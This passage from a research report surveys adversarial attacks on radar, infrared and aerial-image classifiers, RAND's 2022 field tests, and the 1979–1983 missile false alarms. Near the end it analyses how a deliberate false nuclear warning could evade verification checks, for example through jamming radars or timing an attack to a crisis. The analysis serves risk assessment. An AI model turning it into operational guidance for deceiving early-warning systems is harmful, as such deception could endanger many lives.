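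Earlier simulations assumed that the attacker knew the direction from which the radar would look. Lemeire and colleagues dropped this assumption. Like the makers of the turtle, they searched for a single design that works on average over many views, in this case an arrangement of passive reflectors on and around the vehicle. It fooled AConvNet in 69.1% of images. When the attacker knew the exact direction, the rate rose to as much as 99.2%, but they measured this only on the image for which they had computed the arrangement. Arrangements computed on AConvNet also fooled AlexNet, a network for photographs, in 76.9% of cases, but those computed on other networks were less effective against networks they weren't computed on.

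This is still a simulation, and it leaves out pulses that bounce between the reflectors and the vehicle, as well as places where the vehicle blocks the radar's view of a reflector. The attacker must know the radar's specifications and place everything precisely, and has to start again if the vehicle moves relative to the reflectors. Lemeire and colleagues state that nobody has yet physically demonstrated an adversarial attack on a SAR system. In these studies, the radar measured real vehicles, but a computer added the attack. *SAR-AE-SFP* is even further from field conditions.

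*SAR-AE-SFP* (2024) changes how the vehicle itself scatters the radar's signal, and uses simulated images of the vehicles as well. Its classifier reached 100% accuracy on unaltered test images, which suggests that they were easier than real ones. In *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026) designed an attack to resemble electronic jamming. They claim "strong potential for physical realization", which is weaker evidence than a field test. Attackers would also be short of data. *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* (2024) points out that existing attacks either use the target model directly or train a substitute on measured data like the target's. An enemy might have neither, and the paper examines attacks built on synthetic images instead.

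### Fooling the classifier or fooling the radar

Nearly all of the extra reflectors' effect came from their arrangement, which Lemeire and colleagues had fitted to the classifier's weaknesses. When the team placed the same number of reflectors at random, still facing all directions, the success rate fell from 69.1% to 7.4%. The attack therefore differs from an ordinary decoy, because the added bright spots alone did little.

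A dummy tank with the right metal surfaces deceives the radar itself by returning the echo of a tank, much as a heated inflatable tank deceives an infrared camera. A skilled analyst would therefore make the same mistake as the classifier. A transmitter that sends back a convincing copy of a tank's echo would have the same effect without a dummy.

A jammer can make a nonexistent tank appear in a radar image, or it can add a faint pattern that misleads only one network, so the equipment alone doesn't show which kind of deception is being used. Human review doesn't help much here, because an analyst who cannot tell a T-62 from a bulldozer in an ordinary radar image cannot correct the classifier when the image has been altered.

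### When the wrong label is a threat

Eight of the ten MSTAR vehicles are combat vehicles, so an attack's average success rate over all ten classes mainly measures how often it hides a combat vehicle or gets it labelled as a different one. In an example from Peng and colleagues, AConvNet labelled the self-propelled gun a tank with 97.43% confidence. An analyst who relied on that label would misidentify the weapon but would still know that one was present.

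Only the truck and the bulldozer can become false threats, because the other eight labels are all combat vehicles. *An Empirical Study of Fully Black-Box and Universal Adversarial Attack* reports that networks labelled most altered images of the bulldozer as the truck, the anti-aircraft gun or the T-62 tank. The last two are threats, although the attack targeted neither. An attacker who only pushes the classifier away from "bulldozer" may therefore cause a false alarm without choosing a threat label. This is more likely here because eight of the nine wrong labels for a bulldozer are combat vehicles. A surveillance system that also had labels for buses, sheds and rocks could make many more harmless mistakes.

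There is little evidence on whether attackers can choose the false label a model reports. One pixel attack in the comparison by Peng and colleagues aimed at a particular class, the next one on the list. By changing at most 50 pixels, it fooled AConvNet in 53.3% of images, but the researchers counted every wrong class as a success, so the rate for the chosen class could be lower. *Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack on Synthetic Aperture Radar (SAR) Image Recognition*, by Zheng, Han and colleagues, addresses the case that matters most for false threats, in which the attacker wants a specific label from a model whose internals are unknown. This is harder with radar images than with photographs. Radar images have one channel instead of three colours and contain more noise, and a change computed on one model tends to fit that model too closely to work on another.

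Even if an attacker could reliably choose the label a model gives a stored image, it would still be unknown whether radar echoes could produce the same result. Peng, Ye, Lemeire and their colleagues all restricted the attacker to simulated objects and counted any error as a success. They do not report how often an attacker could make a model label a bulldozer as a particular tank. They also always started with a vehicle, so they did not measure how often an attack could make a model report a tank in an empty field.

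### Infrared images

An infrared camera records the heat a surface gives off, which depends on the surface's temperature and its emissivity, or how readily it radiates heat. A printed colour pattern may therefore be invisible to the camera. *AdvDyn* (2026) describes how patterns made with heat blur at their edges and drift as temperatures change. It proposes surfaces whose emissivity can be changed electrically while their temperature stays the same, so that a pattern could adapt to the scene.

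Unlike the radar attacks, some infrared attacks have worked on real objects in front of real cameras. Yong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection*, hid people from a detector with specially shaped pieces of heat-blocking material. The attack succeeded over 88% of the time at distances of more than 25 metres. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) lists earlier attacks on infrared detectors, many of which also aimed to hide pedestrians. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) argues that existing methods often have to compute a new pattern for each use, and may have to remake or reposition the material. Attacks that fabricate threats would presumably face the same practical limits as these hiding attacks.

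*AirflowAttack* (2026) targets vision-language models that interpret infrared images taken from above, using a single computed pattern that resembles turbulent warm air. The pattern changed the models' classification of a scene in 48.5% of cases on average, compared with 27.7% to 37.0% for earlier infrared methods. When computed on one model and tested on five related ones, it changed between 94.4% and 98.8% of the answers. It also made some models more confident in reporting heat cues, which is a step towards a false positive. However, the success rate measures changed scene labels rather than invented threats.

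No public study appears to attack a classifier of missile plumes, the hot exhaust that warning satellites look for. Such a study may be classified or have a title that doesn't mention missiles, so its apparent absence is weak evidence that nobody has tried, and no evidence that such a classifier would resist an attack. The nearest published experiment may be in *Deep adversarial attack on target detection systems* (Osahor and Nasrabadi, 2021). Small changes to stored infrared images made a detector miss targets that an expert could still recognise. This attack hides real targets rather than creating false ones, and it requires access to the image data.

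Results with pedestrians are weak evidence about missile plumes. A person 25 metres away covers many pixels, so an attacker can alter the image by changing the shape of the heat-blocking material. A missile seen from orbit may cover only a few pixels, so a model would probably depend more on how bright it is and how that changes over time. To fabricate a launch without hacking into the data, an attacker would need a decoy that gives off heat visible from space and behaves much like a rocket.

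## RAND's tests against overhead surveillance

In December 2022, the RAND Corporation published a study by Zhang and colleagues on whether an enemy could use adversarial attacks against US forces in practice. They attacked models that analyse camera images, radar images and intercepted speech, and concluded that attacks designed to hide objects are less of a risk to the US military than academic research implies. This conclusion does not cover false threats, which they did not set out to study, but some of their experiments did produce false detections.

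### The scenario

In the study's near-future scenario, the US side, "Blue", is looking for a valuable asset belonging to an enemy, "Red". Blue has aerial cameras, synthetic aperture radar and intercepted communications, but its analysts can look at only a small part of what these sensors collect. A model therefore searches the data from each sensor, and a fusion system combines the results. Because the target is important, analysts check every positive detection.

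Red can either hide the asset or use decoys to flood the analysts with false positives. Zhang and colleagues examined only hiding, citing limited resources, limited time and the sponsor's preference. Their key findings are limited to hiding, but in their online summary they also state without qualification that adversarial attacks pose less risk than research implies. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) cites the study just as broadly, to support the claim that adversarial AI in general may fail in real-world situations.

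### How much secrecy helped

RAND first measured how much an attacker needs to know about a model. The researchers trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a public collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, and attacked it with the fast gradient sign method. They changed the stored images directly and counted any wrong label as a success. An attacker who lacked the model's parameters had to build the attack using a substitute model.

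| What the attacker knew | Images the model labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| No attack | 73% |
| Everything (white-box) | 8% |
| Training data and network design | 10% |
| Network design only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Neither (black-box) | 18% |

Random guessing would be right 10% of the time, so even the least informed attacker made the model almost useless. Complete secrecy preserved only ten percentage points of accuracy.

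Zhang and colleagues nevertheless advise the military to keep its models secret, above all their parameters and training data. Their results give little support for putting those two first. Knowing the parameters gained the attacker two points, and knowing the network design helped slightly more than knowing the training data. Differences this small could be due to chance. The researchers also suspect that CIFAR-10 is so uniform that any substitute model will resemble the target. A secret military sensor might be harder to imitate, and they recommend that the Department of Defense repeat the test on its own models.

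Keeping a model secret may protect better against false threats than against attacks that hide real ones, because an attacker creating a false threat has to make a model they cannot see give one particular wrong answer. In the stop-sign tests by Zhao and colleagues, the false sign carried over to some detectors far better than to others. RAND's experiment cannot settle this because it counted any error as a success for the attacker.

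The team also tested two ways Blue could respond to a leak. The first is to train spare models on different parts of the data and switch to one if an enemy steals the model in use. But a model trained on a third of the data is weaker. Under the black-box attack, such models labelled only 10% to 12% of images correctly, compared with 18% for the full model. Switching would therefore be little better than keeping the stolen model, which labelled 8% correctly. The second is to scramble the pixels in a secret way before the model receives them. This made attacks much less effective whatever the attacker knew, but it also reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary images by 20%.

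### The Jeep in the desert

For the field test, the team drove a Jeep around a property in the Californian desert while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet (120 metres). They fixed printed patches to the Jeep and laid others along its route. The detectors were versions of Faster R-CNN, trained on satellite, aircraft or drone images, and the attackers had full knowledge of them.

When the researchers inserted the patches into stored images, detection scores fell to nearly zero. In the field, the patches sometimes confused the detectors at about 100 feet (30 metres), where a model might report the Jeep as two objects. Above that height, the camera no longer recorded the pattern clearly enough for the patches to work.

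In the team's technical paper, *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report that they could not find a single aerial frame in which the patches worked as intended. This is compatible with the account above if detecting the Jeep as two vehicles does not count as success, though that error would make a system that counts vehicles report one too many.

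The paper also contains the team's best evidence on false threats. The patches were designed to make the detector's errors as large as possible, and in stored images they often did this by producing many false detections inside the patch. Recall measures the share of real vehicles a detector finds, while precision also falls when the detector reports false ones. For the model trained on drone images of a Humvee, a military vehicle, the larger patch cut average precision from 0.71 to 0.02 but average recall only from 0.77 to 0.73. The model still found nearly as many Humvees, so false detections must account for most of the drop in precision. For the model trained on aircraft images, the same kind of patch cut recall from 0.62 to 0.01, which means the detector also missed almost all the real cars.

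The patches still had an effect after printing. When the researchers photographed them close up with a phone, a detector reported many objects that were not there, but it reported none on a blank white wall. It reported no false objects on the patches in a phone picture of the whole Jeep, which suggests that scale or lighting was the problem. The attack did not aim for a particular label, so the close-up pictures do not show that anyone could make a detector report a chosen weapon.

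### Is 100 feet a real limit?

One reason for the failure is a mismatch in size. In the satellite images, each pixel covered 30 centimetres of ground, so a patch 160 pixels wide represented a square 48 metres across. The team printed it 1.2 metres wide, about 40 times smaller. Even shrinking a patch to 89.5% of its original size in a stored image removed its effect. Athalye and colleagues had made their turtle robust by optimising over many views, but the RAND team varied the size during optimisation for only one patch. The test is therefore better evidence about patches made for one scale than about the best an attacker could do.

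Distance also limits better-designed patches. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, calculate how much of a pattern each camera pixel has to cover:

*ρ* = *R* · *g* / *s*,

where *R* is the number of coloured cells along one side of the pattern, *s* is the length of that side, and *g* is the width of ground that one pixel covers. For a pattern of 256 cells across 2 metres and a pixel that covers 5.6 centimetres, *ρ* is about 7. Each pixel then averages roughly 50 cells, and the fine detail is lost. The attacker can use coarser cells, but then has far fewer of them to work with.

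Shrestha and colleagues took this limit and their printer's colours into account when they designed patches to hide vehicles. Their physical test detected no effect, but it was too small to rule out the 12.1% success rate that their simulation had predicted. It could rule out only rates above 13.3%.

In another field test, patches worked from higher up than RAND's did. For *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) put printed patches on car roofs and filmed them from 40 and 60 metres up. Sixty metres is about twice the height at which RAND's patches stopped working. The patches were about as wide as RAND's, but they cut the detector's average scores for the cars by 25% to 80%. The researchers had full knowledge of the detector and had optimised the patches on pictures of the two test sites, at roughly the size the patches would have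 in the image. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) presents the same physical measurements, so it is not a second confirmation.

The 100-foot limit is thus specific to RAND's patches and camera, but attackers still face a severe problem at the distances that matter in war. Zhang and colleagues consider an aircraft 250 kilometres away and estimate that Red would need patches at least the size of football fields. A patch that large cannot hide a moving vehicle. This matters less for a false threat, which involves no real vehicle, but parking a dummy launcher would be easier than painting such a patch.

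### Radar reflectors and altered voices

For radar, the team trained a detector to find and identify vehicles, using a public data set that places images of the ten MSTAR vehicles in larger radar scenes. They then simulated corner reflectors, metal shapes about a foot wide that appear as bright spots in radar images.

| Test | Average precision |
|---|---|
| No reflectors | 57% |
| Reflector on each vehicle | 32% |
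| Reflectors at random places in the scene | 57% |
| Reflector on each vehicle, after retraining | 56% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that reflectors are a poor way to hide a vehicle, because Blue can retrain the model and the bright spots attract attention. Randomly placed reflectors did not lower the detector's precision, as they should have if it had often mistaken them for vehicles. A bright spot alone was apparently not enough to make the detector report a vehicle that wasn't there. The team did not look for arrangements of reflectors that would.

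They also left out transmitters that can add false information anywhere in a radar image. They reasoned that such a signal fools people as well as models, so an enemy who has the equipment gains little by aiming only at the AI. That is a sensible way to judge what AI adds to the risk, but it excludes what may be the most practical way to put a false vehicle in a radar image.

In the speech test, simple methods lowered a model's accuracy at identifying speakers more than a sophisticated one did. The model identified the speakers of unaltered Mandarin recordings with 82% accuracy. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which computes a change to the sound, reduced this to 70%. Adding static reduced it to 56%, and lowering the sampling rate reduced it to 32%. Even a 10% cut in the sampling rate did serious harm to accuracy, though people could not hear the difference. The comparison put the Carlini-Wagner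 attack at a disadvantage, because its inventors had designed it to fool transcription models, not models that identify speakers.

On the task it was made for, the attack altered a recording of the words "we plan on retreating" so that a transcription model wrote "continue forward", while people still heard the original. This is the closest RAND came to fabricating a threat, because the attacker chose the false message, which is not possible with static. The attack required full knowledge of the model and stopped working when the recording was sent by radio. In one radio test, however, static also made the unaltered recordings impossible to transcribe, so that test provides little evidence about the attack. Red could also plant a false order in Blue's intercepts much more easily by having someone read it aloud.

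### One frame in a hundred

Zhang and colleagues also argue that hiding a moving vehicle from video is harder than a high success rate suggests. If a patch hides the vehicle in 99% of frames, a detector running at 30 frames a second still finds it once every 3.3 seconds on average. They expect a clever algorithm to turn these detections into an accurate track.

The same arithmetic works against a system that is trying to avoid false alarms. Suppose a harmless scene makes the detector report a launcher in 5% of frames, independently of one another. If one frame is enough to raise an alarm, the chance of a false alarm within a second is

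1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%.

Requiring several frames lowers this chance, but it also makes a hidden vehicle harder to find:

| Frames required, out of 30 | False alarm within a second | Hidden vehicle found within a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 26% |
| 3 | 19% | 0.3% |
| 15 | about 2 in a trillion | practically never |

With the strictest rule, the system would raise a false alarm about once in 14,000 years of continuous video, if each second counts separately. But it would never find the vehicle, which RAND expects to be exposed every 3.3 seconds. RAND's argument therefore depends on an algorithm that uses isolated detections, which it could do by checking whether they fit the path of one vehicle. At 50 km/h, for example, a vehicle would move about 46 metres between detections, while random errors would be scattered over the scene.

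Both calculations assume that errors in different frames are independent, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in a note. A printed pattern makes independence unlikely, because the pattern never changes, and the angle, distance and light hardly change in a thirtieth of a second.

If a drone films a painted roof for a minute and the detector again reports a launcher in 5% of frames, that makes 90 false detections. If the pattern works only from one part of the flight path, all 90 may come within the same three seconds. The 15-frame rule then raises a false alarm on every pass, instead of almost never. The one-frame rule looks better than before, because only about 7% of randomly chosen seconds contain a false detection.

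The effect of hiding a vehicle changes in the same way. If a patch fails in 1% of frames during a ten-minute flight, the vehicle may be visible for six seconds in a row and hidden for the rest. The detections would then be far too close together to give the steady track that RAND describes.

Woo and Lee suggest checking whether detections are consistent over time, because a patch may cause unusual responses from one frame to the next. This could catch a pattern that works only intermittently as the drone moves, but not one that works steadily, since a false launcher that stays in the same place looks just like a parked one. In that case, more frames from the same position add little evidence, so a view from another height or direction is more useful.

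### Retraining and multiple scales

RAND's case for retraining draws on electronic warfare in the Second World War, when each side kept finding ways to defeat the other's radar and radio. The side that noticed a failure and replaced the equipment sooner had the advantage. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a software update for an AI system takes hours and training staff takes weeks. They argue that an attack works only once if Blue discovers it, because Blue can then train the model on it.

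The radar experiment supports this for one simple attack, in which the reflectors were always at the centre of the vehicle. It doesn't show that the retrained model would resist a different arrangement. In the radar tests by Peng and colleagues, training against one kind of attack gave almost no protection against another. Retraining also comes too late to help when leaders must judge a false warning within minutes.

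The advice on scale follows from how fragile the patches are. Blue could resize each image several times, run a model suited to each size, and combine the results. A patch that hides a vehicle at one scale would probably fail at another. But if the system accepts a detection at any one scale, an attacker also needs to fool it at only one scale to create a false threat. With three scales and an independent 5% chance of a false detection at each, the overall chance rises to 14%. Requiring all three to agree lowers it to about 0.01%, but then hiding a real vehicle at one scale is enough to make the system miss it. RAND mentions a better option, which is to send the image to a person when the scales disagree. An attacker who knows about the defence can also optimise a pattern for a range of sizes.

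### Fusion and the Uber crash

RAND expects an attack on one kind of sensor to fail against a system that uses several. A printed patch, for instance, would not affect radar or intercepted speech. The study's main evidence is an accident that involved no attacker. It includes no experiment on sensor fusion, such as the attacks by Hallyburton and colleagues on cameras and laser scanners.

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Zhang and colleagues use the case to show that several sensors can fail at once, so that a majority vote among them gives the wrong answer. They also infer that the car relied on individual sensors as detections came in and did not fuse their data.

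The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the crash, gives a different account. The car's software did combine laser, radar and camera data, giving priority to some sensors and to recent observations. Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the software labelled her a vehicle. It then switched repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other", and later between "bicycle" and "other". It never labelled her a pedestrian, although RAND says it eventually identified her correctly.

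The software discarded its record of her earlier movements each time the label changed, so it kept predicting that she would stand still or move along the next lane. It recognised that she was in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before the impact. The crash is evidence that badly designed fusion can fail, which supports RAND's warning that a simple vote may not be enough.

The NTSB report also describes a precaution against false alarms that RAND does not discuss. Uber had worried that the car would brake violently for hazards that did not exist, so its engineers made the software wait one second before emergency braking. This delay took up one of the last 1.2 seconds before the crash. The precaution relied on the human operator to step in, but she was looking down, and her phone was streaming a television show.

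RAND recommends that a fusion system keep an object's history even when its label changes. Keeping that history would have helped the car predict the woman's path. But it could also make a fabricated object more convincing, because each new false detection would add to an existing track. A surveillance system that keeps histories also needs a rule for deleting a track when another sensor with a clear view of the same place finds nothing there.

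## The false missile warnings of 1979, 1980 and 1983

The United States has long relied on two kinds of sensor to warn of a nuclear attack, and declassified records show how this system handled false alarms in 1979 and 1980. A Soviet false alarm in 1983 is less well documented. The causes were test data in 1979, a faulty chip in 1980 and, according to the usual account, sunlight in 1983. None of the alarms was an evasion attack or involved a trained neural network. The cases show which checks exposed an accidental false warning, but not how often an attacker would succeed.

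### From a rocket motor to the president

US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) described the American warning system of the time in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. Satellites detected the heat of a missile's motor shortly after launch, and the system compared it with earlier recordings of heat from Soviet missiles. Radars on the ground then tracked the missile. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) radars scanned for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), and the PAVE PAWS radars scanned for missiles launched from submarines off the US coasts.

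The data went to four command posts. The main one belonged to NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that judges whether North America is under attack. The others were a centre in the Pentagon, its backup in Maryland, and the headquarters of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers. The satellites and PAVE PAWS sent their data directly to all four posts. The other radars sent theirs only to NORAD, which analysed everything and sent its results to the other three posts. Officers there could therefore compare the direct sensor data on a submarine attack with NORAD's analysis.

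When the data were ambiguous or suggested a threat, the posts conferred at one of three levels. Duty officers began with a missile display conference. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and forces took their first steps to survive an attack. A missile attack conference would have included the president.

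| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

That is almost seven routine conferences a day, and a possible threat about every four days. All the routine conferences followed either a real physical signal or a change to the sensors. The satellites had to be sensitive enough not to miss a launch, but some natural events give off heat much as a missile does. Hart and Goldwater call this balance "a continuing problem". A designer faces the same trade-off when setting a classifier's threshold.

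Faulty computers and communications equipment also produced false messages. NORAD estimated that there were two or three a year, but nobody kept records of them before June 1980.

### What radar can confirm, and when

In missile warning, dual phenomenology means using both a satellite that detects heat from a burning motor and a radar that detects an object in flight. A fire might trigger a false warning from the satellite but not from the radar.

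The two sensors do not see a missile at the same time, because the Earth's curvature hides a distant missile from radar until it has climbed high enough. Ignoring the bending of radar waves in the atmosphere, the necessary height is

*h* = *R* · (1 / cos(*d*/*R*) − 1),

where *R* is the Earth's radius, *d* is the distance along the ground from the radar to the point below the missile, and the angle *d*/*R* is in radians. At 3,000 kilometres, the missile has to be about 780 kilometres up before the radar can detect it.

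An ICBM takes about 30 minutes to arrive. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified records with commentary, satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes of warning and the BMEWS radars about 15. For the 10 to 15 minutes in between, the radars would detect nothing even if the attack were real. A lack of radar detections would be strong evidence that the satellite warning was false only after that period.

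Radar can detect a submarine-launched missile within minutes of launch, but the flight is short, and an older coastal system gave only three to seven minutes of warning. On 3 October 1979, a radar misidentified part of a rocket falling from orbit as a missile launched off Oregon. William Odom, a military aide at the White House, took the call at four in the morning. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) recounts that he wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

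Two sensors can also correctly detect a launch that threatens nobody. In March 1980, Soviet forces fired missiles from the Kuril Islands area for training, and one missile's projected path crossed Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980) reports in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the conference ended after five minutes, once officers knew that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east. A second sensor that only confirmed the launch would not have helped. The sensors had to show where the missile was going, just as sensors facing the frustum attack on driverless cars have to show where an object is.

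Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, write that the US system now triggers an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems detect a potential threat. If the second is a ground radar, waiting for it could use up half an ICBM's flight time. In 1980, the bombers in effect followed the "either" rule and did not wait for a second system. In *False Missile Alerts*, a memo to President Carter, Defense Secretary Harold Brown (1980) explains that the bombers' alert status had to rise on any indication of missiles, however unlikely, so that an attack would not catch them on the ground.

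### November 1979: a test attack on the live display

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet attack, which the National Security Archive puts at 1,400 missiles. The warning came from a test scenario that had entered the live warning system. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats this. The National Security Archive calls the story a distortion, because the simulated attack came from software that was testing NORAD's computers and somehow reached the regular display. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that four months of investigation had not reproduced the exact failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

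The system automatically passed the warning to the other command posts, as designed. The Pentagon called a threat assessment conference. Ten fighters took off, and so did the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, without the president on board.

Brown described the incident to Carter in a memo that the White House filed with Odom (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed anomalies because they could see data directly from the sensors. The satellites were working normally and showed no launches. The radars were also working and had detected none of the more than 200 submarine-launched missiles that NORAD's display showed on their way. The conference judged the warning false in less than six minutes. A short history, *November 9, 1979*, gives eight minutes from the first test data to NORAD's assessment.

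Accounts also differ on how far the alert went. Kimball (2019) writes that US bomber and missile forces went on full alert, but Brown wrote in his memo that no nuclear forces went on higher alert. The memo is probably the better source, because Brown wrote it within two weeks of the incident and it was secret, so he was not trying to calm the public.

Brown assured Carter that the incident could not happen again, because nobody would connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone first. Yet the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) records that test data passed as real twice more within four months. On 5 March, the computer of a new radar treated a simulated target as real. On 6 March, an operator in Australia set a switch to the wrong position. The second error was harmless because everyone involved in the test had received 72 hours' notice and recognised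 the problem at once, but an attacker would not give such notice.

### June 1980: random 2s

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. The messages had the same format as a real warning, but with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In May and June 1980, a chip costing less than 50 cents began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random. The chip was in the equipment that prepared the messages for sending, after NORAD's computers had analysed the data. NORAD's own screens therefore stayed clear, and its staff could not see what the other posts were receiving.

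The first false numbers appeared on 28 May. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and the backup post in Maryland briefly showed 9,000, but nobody raised the alert. A much longer alarm began early on 3 June. The timeline below follows Pavel Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), which reconstructs it from official accounts that disagree on some details.

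| Minutes from the start | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's display shows 2 missiles from submarines, then 200 |
| 2 | SAC sends bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 3 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| About 4 | SAC's display has cleared; crews stop the engines but stay aboard |
| 6 | SAC's display shows 2,020 ICBMs |
| 12 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 missiles from submarines |
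| 14 | The Pentagon calls a missile display conference; soon its display shows 220 ICBMs that have already hit |
| 15 | NORAD judges the information false |
| 24 | The Pentagon calls a threat assessment conference |
| 26 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 29 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
| 32 | The conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

Officers told Hart and Goldwater that they doubted the warning because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and the command posts were receiving different numbers. Brown says the right people recognised the error within two or three minutes, but the alarm lasted ten times as long. Hart and Goldwater say the second, higher-level conference was held to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this explanation far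 too generous, because NORAD had already called the information false and the officers could have stopped much earlier.

The alarm may have come close to reaching the president. According to Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary, Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to report 250 missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski believed the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. He was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom told him that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates this to November 1979, whereas Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. The fact that Odom woke Brzezinski fits the June date, when the false alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington.

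On 6 June, NORAD was trying to find the fault by running its computers in the same configuration as three days earlier when the false missiles appeared again. New software meant to catch them failed, and SAC's crews started their engines again. The missile display conference ended four minutes after the first false numbers, but SAC kept its alert going for another 13 minutes.

Investigators blamed the chip, although Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make it fail again in tests. Podvig points out that random 2s also don't quite explain the 9,000 missiles in May or a display of 6 missiles on 6 June.

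NORAD removed the space for missile numbers from the test message and added a display of what it was sending out. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also ordered that forces should not move in response to computer-generated warnings unless direct sensor data confirmed the threat, according to a military command history published by the National Security Archive.

### September 1983: five missiles

On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched several Minuteman ICBMs. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov received repeated launch warnings at a centre near Moscow (UPI, 2019). He judged them false and reported a false alarm. The usual explanation is that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as the glow of rocket motors.

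The false signal in this case came from the sensors themselves, so comparing the display with the satellites' data could not reveal the error the way it had in the United States. Ground radars could show whether the attack was real, but only later. If Soviet radars detected ICBMs about as late as American ones did, they would have detected nothing for the first 10 to 15 minutes even in a real attack. Petrov recalled in later interviews that he had decided within minutes. No released Soviet record gives the timing as precisely as Brown's memos do for the American alarms.

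Petrov's best-known reason for judging the warning false was that the satellites had reported only five missiles, and he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five. Podvig accepts this reasoning but says the real story is "a bit more complicated".

The 1983 false alarm is the closest of the three to a classifier's mistake, because the system classified a harmless natural signal as a missile launch. Unlike in an evasion attack, nobody had designed the signal to cause that error.

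### Would the same checks catch a deliberate warning?

Hart and Goldwater had already considered that someone might introduce false data on purpose. They noted that confusion continued after officers had recognised the June warning as false, and asked whether the officers could have handled a real attack that followed such data. An enemy who introduces false data before an attack wants the defenders to doubt the true warning. Brown also worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one.

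An attacker who wants people to believe the false warning has to get past the checks that worked in these cases:

| Check | When it helped | How a deliberate false warning could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the display with direct sensor data | 1979, 1980 | The false signal enters at the sensor, so both show it |
| Compare the command posts | 1980 | All posts receive the same false data, as they did in 1979 |
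| Look for confirmation from another type of sensor | 1979, 1980 | Leaders decide before radar could see anything, or the attacker deceives the radar too |
| Ask whether the attack makes military sense | 1980, 1983 | The false attack has a realistic size and pattern |
| Ask whether an attack is likely at that moment | 1979 | The attacker waits for a crisis |

The last check is the easiest to defeat, because an attacker can choose a week when tension is already high. The Union of Concerned Scientists attributes some of the scepticism in 1979 to low tension between the two countries. The warning Petrov received came at a tense time, since Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner earlier that month.

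Faking a realistic attack is harder than the table suggests, because the checks work together. A full Soviet or American first strike would have involved hundreds of missiles. Someone who breaks into the warning network can add hundreds of missiles to a display as easily as two, but direct data from the sensors would contradict the display, as in 1979. To make the satellites record hundreds of launches, an attacker would have to produce convincing heat sources at hundreds of places, probably inside the supposed aggressor's territory. Faking a few launches would take much less effort, but they would look as odd as the five Petrov saw.

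These checks give less protection when a small attack is plausible. A submarine might fire a few missiles at a capital to kill the country's leaders before they can respond, and a state with only a few dozen missiles could not launch hundreds. In either case, seeing only five missiles would no longer be a reason to doubt the warning.

The attacker could also jam the confirming radar so that it could not show that the sky was empty. Officers would then lack the evidence that ended the American alarms, and they might take the jamming itself as a sign of attack. Faking matching radar tracks would be more convincing but much harder, because each track would have to appear at the right time and follow the path that the satellite data implied.

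Evasion attacks could weaken the first two checks. If an attacker altered the data on its way to a classifier, officers with a separate, untouched feed could still notice that the two didn't match. But they might not be able to read the raw data, or their feed might also pass through a classifier. Podvig asks readers to imagine the 1980 display as an assessment by a sophisticated AI algorithm. A call to NORAD might not resolve the doubt if nobody there knew how the algorithm had reached its answer.

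In 1985, GAO, the US Congress's auditor, criticised NORAD because its computers and those of other command posts did not process data identically. But if every post ran the same trained classifier on the same satellite data, one adversarial example could fool them all, and officers who compared their displays would find that they agreed.

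## Trained classifiers in nuclear early warning

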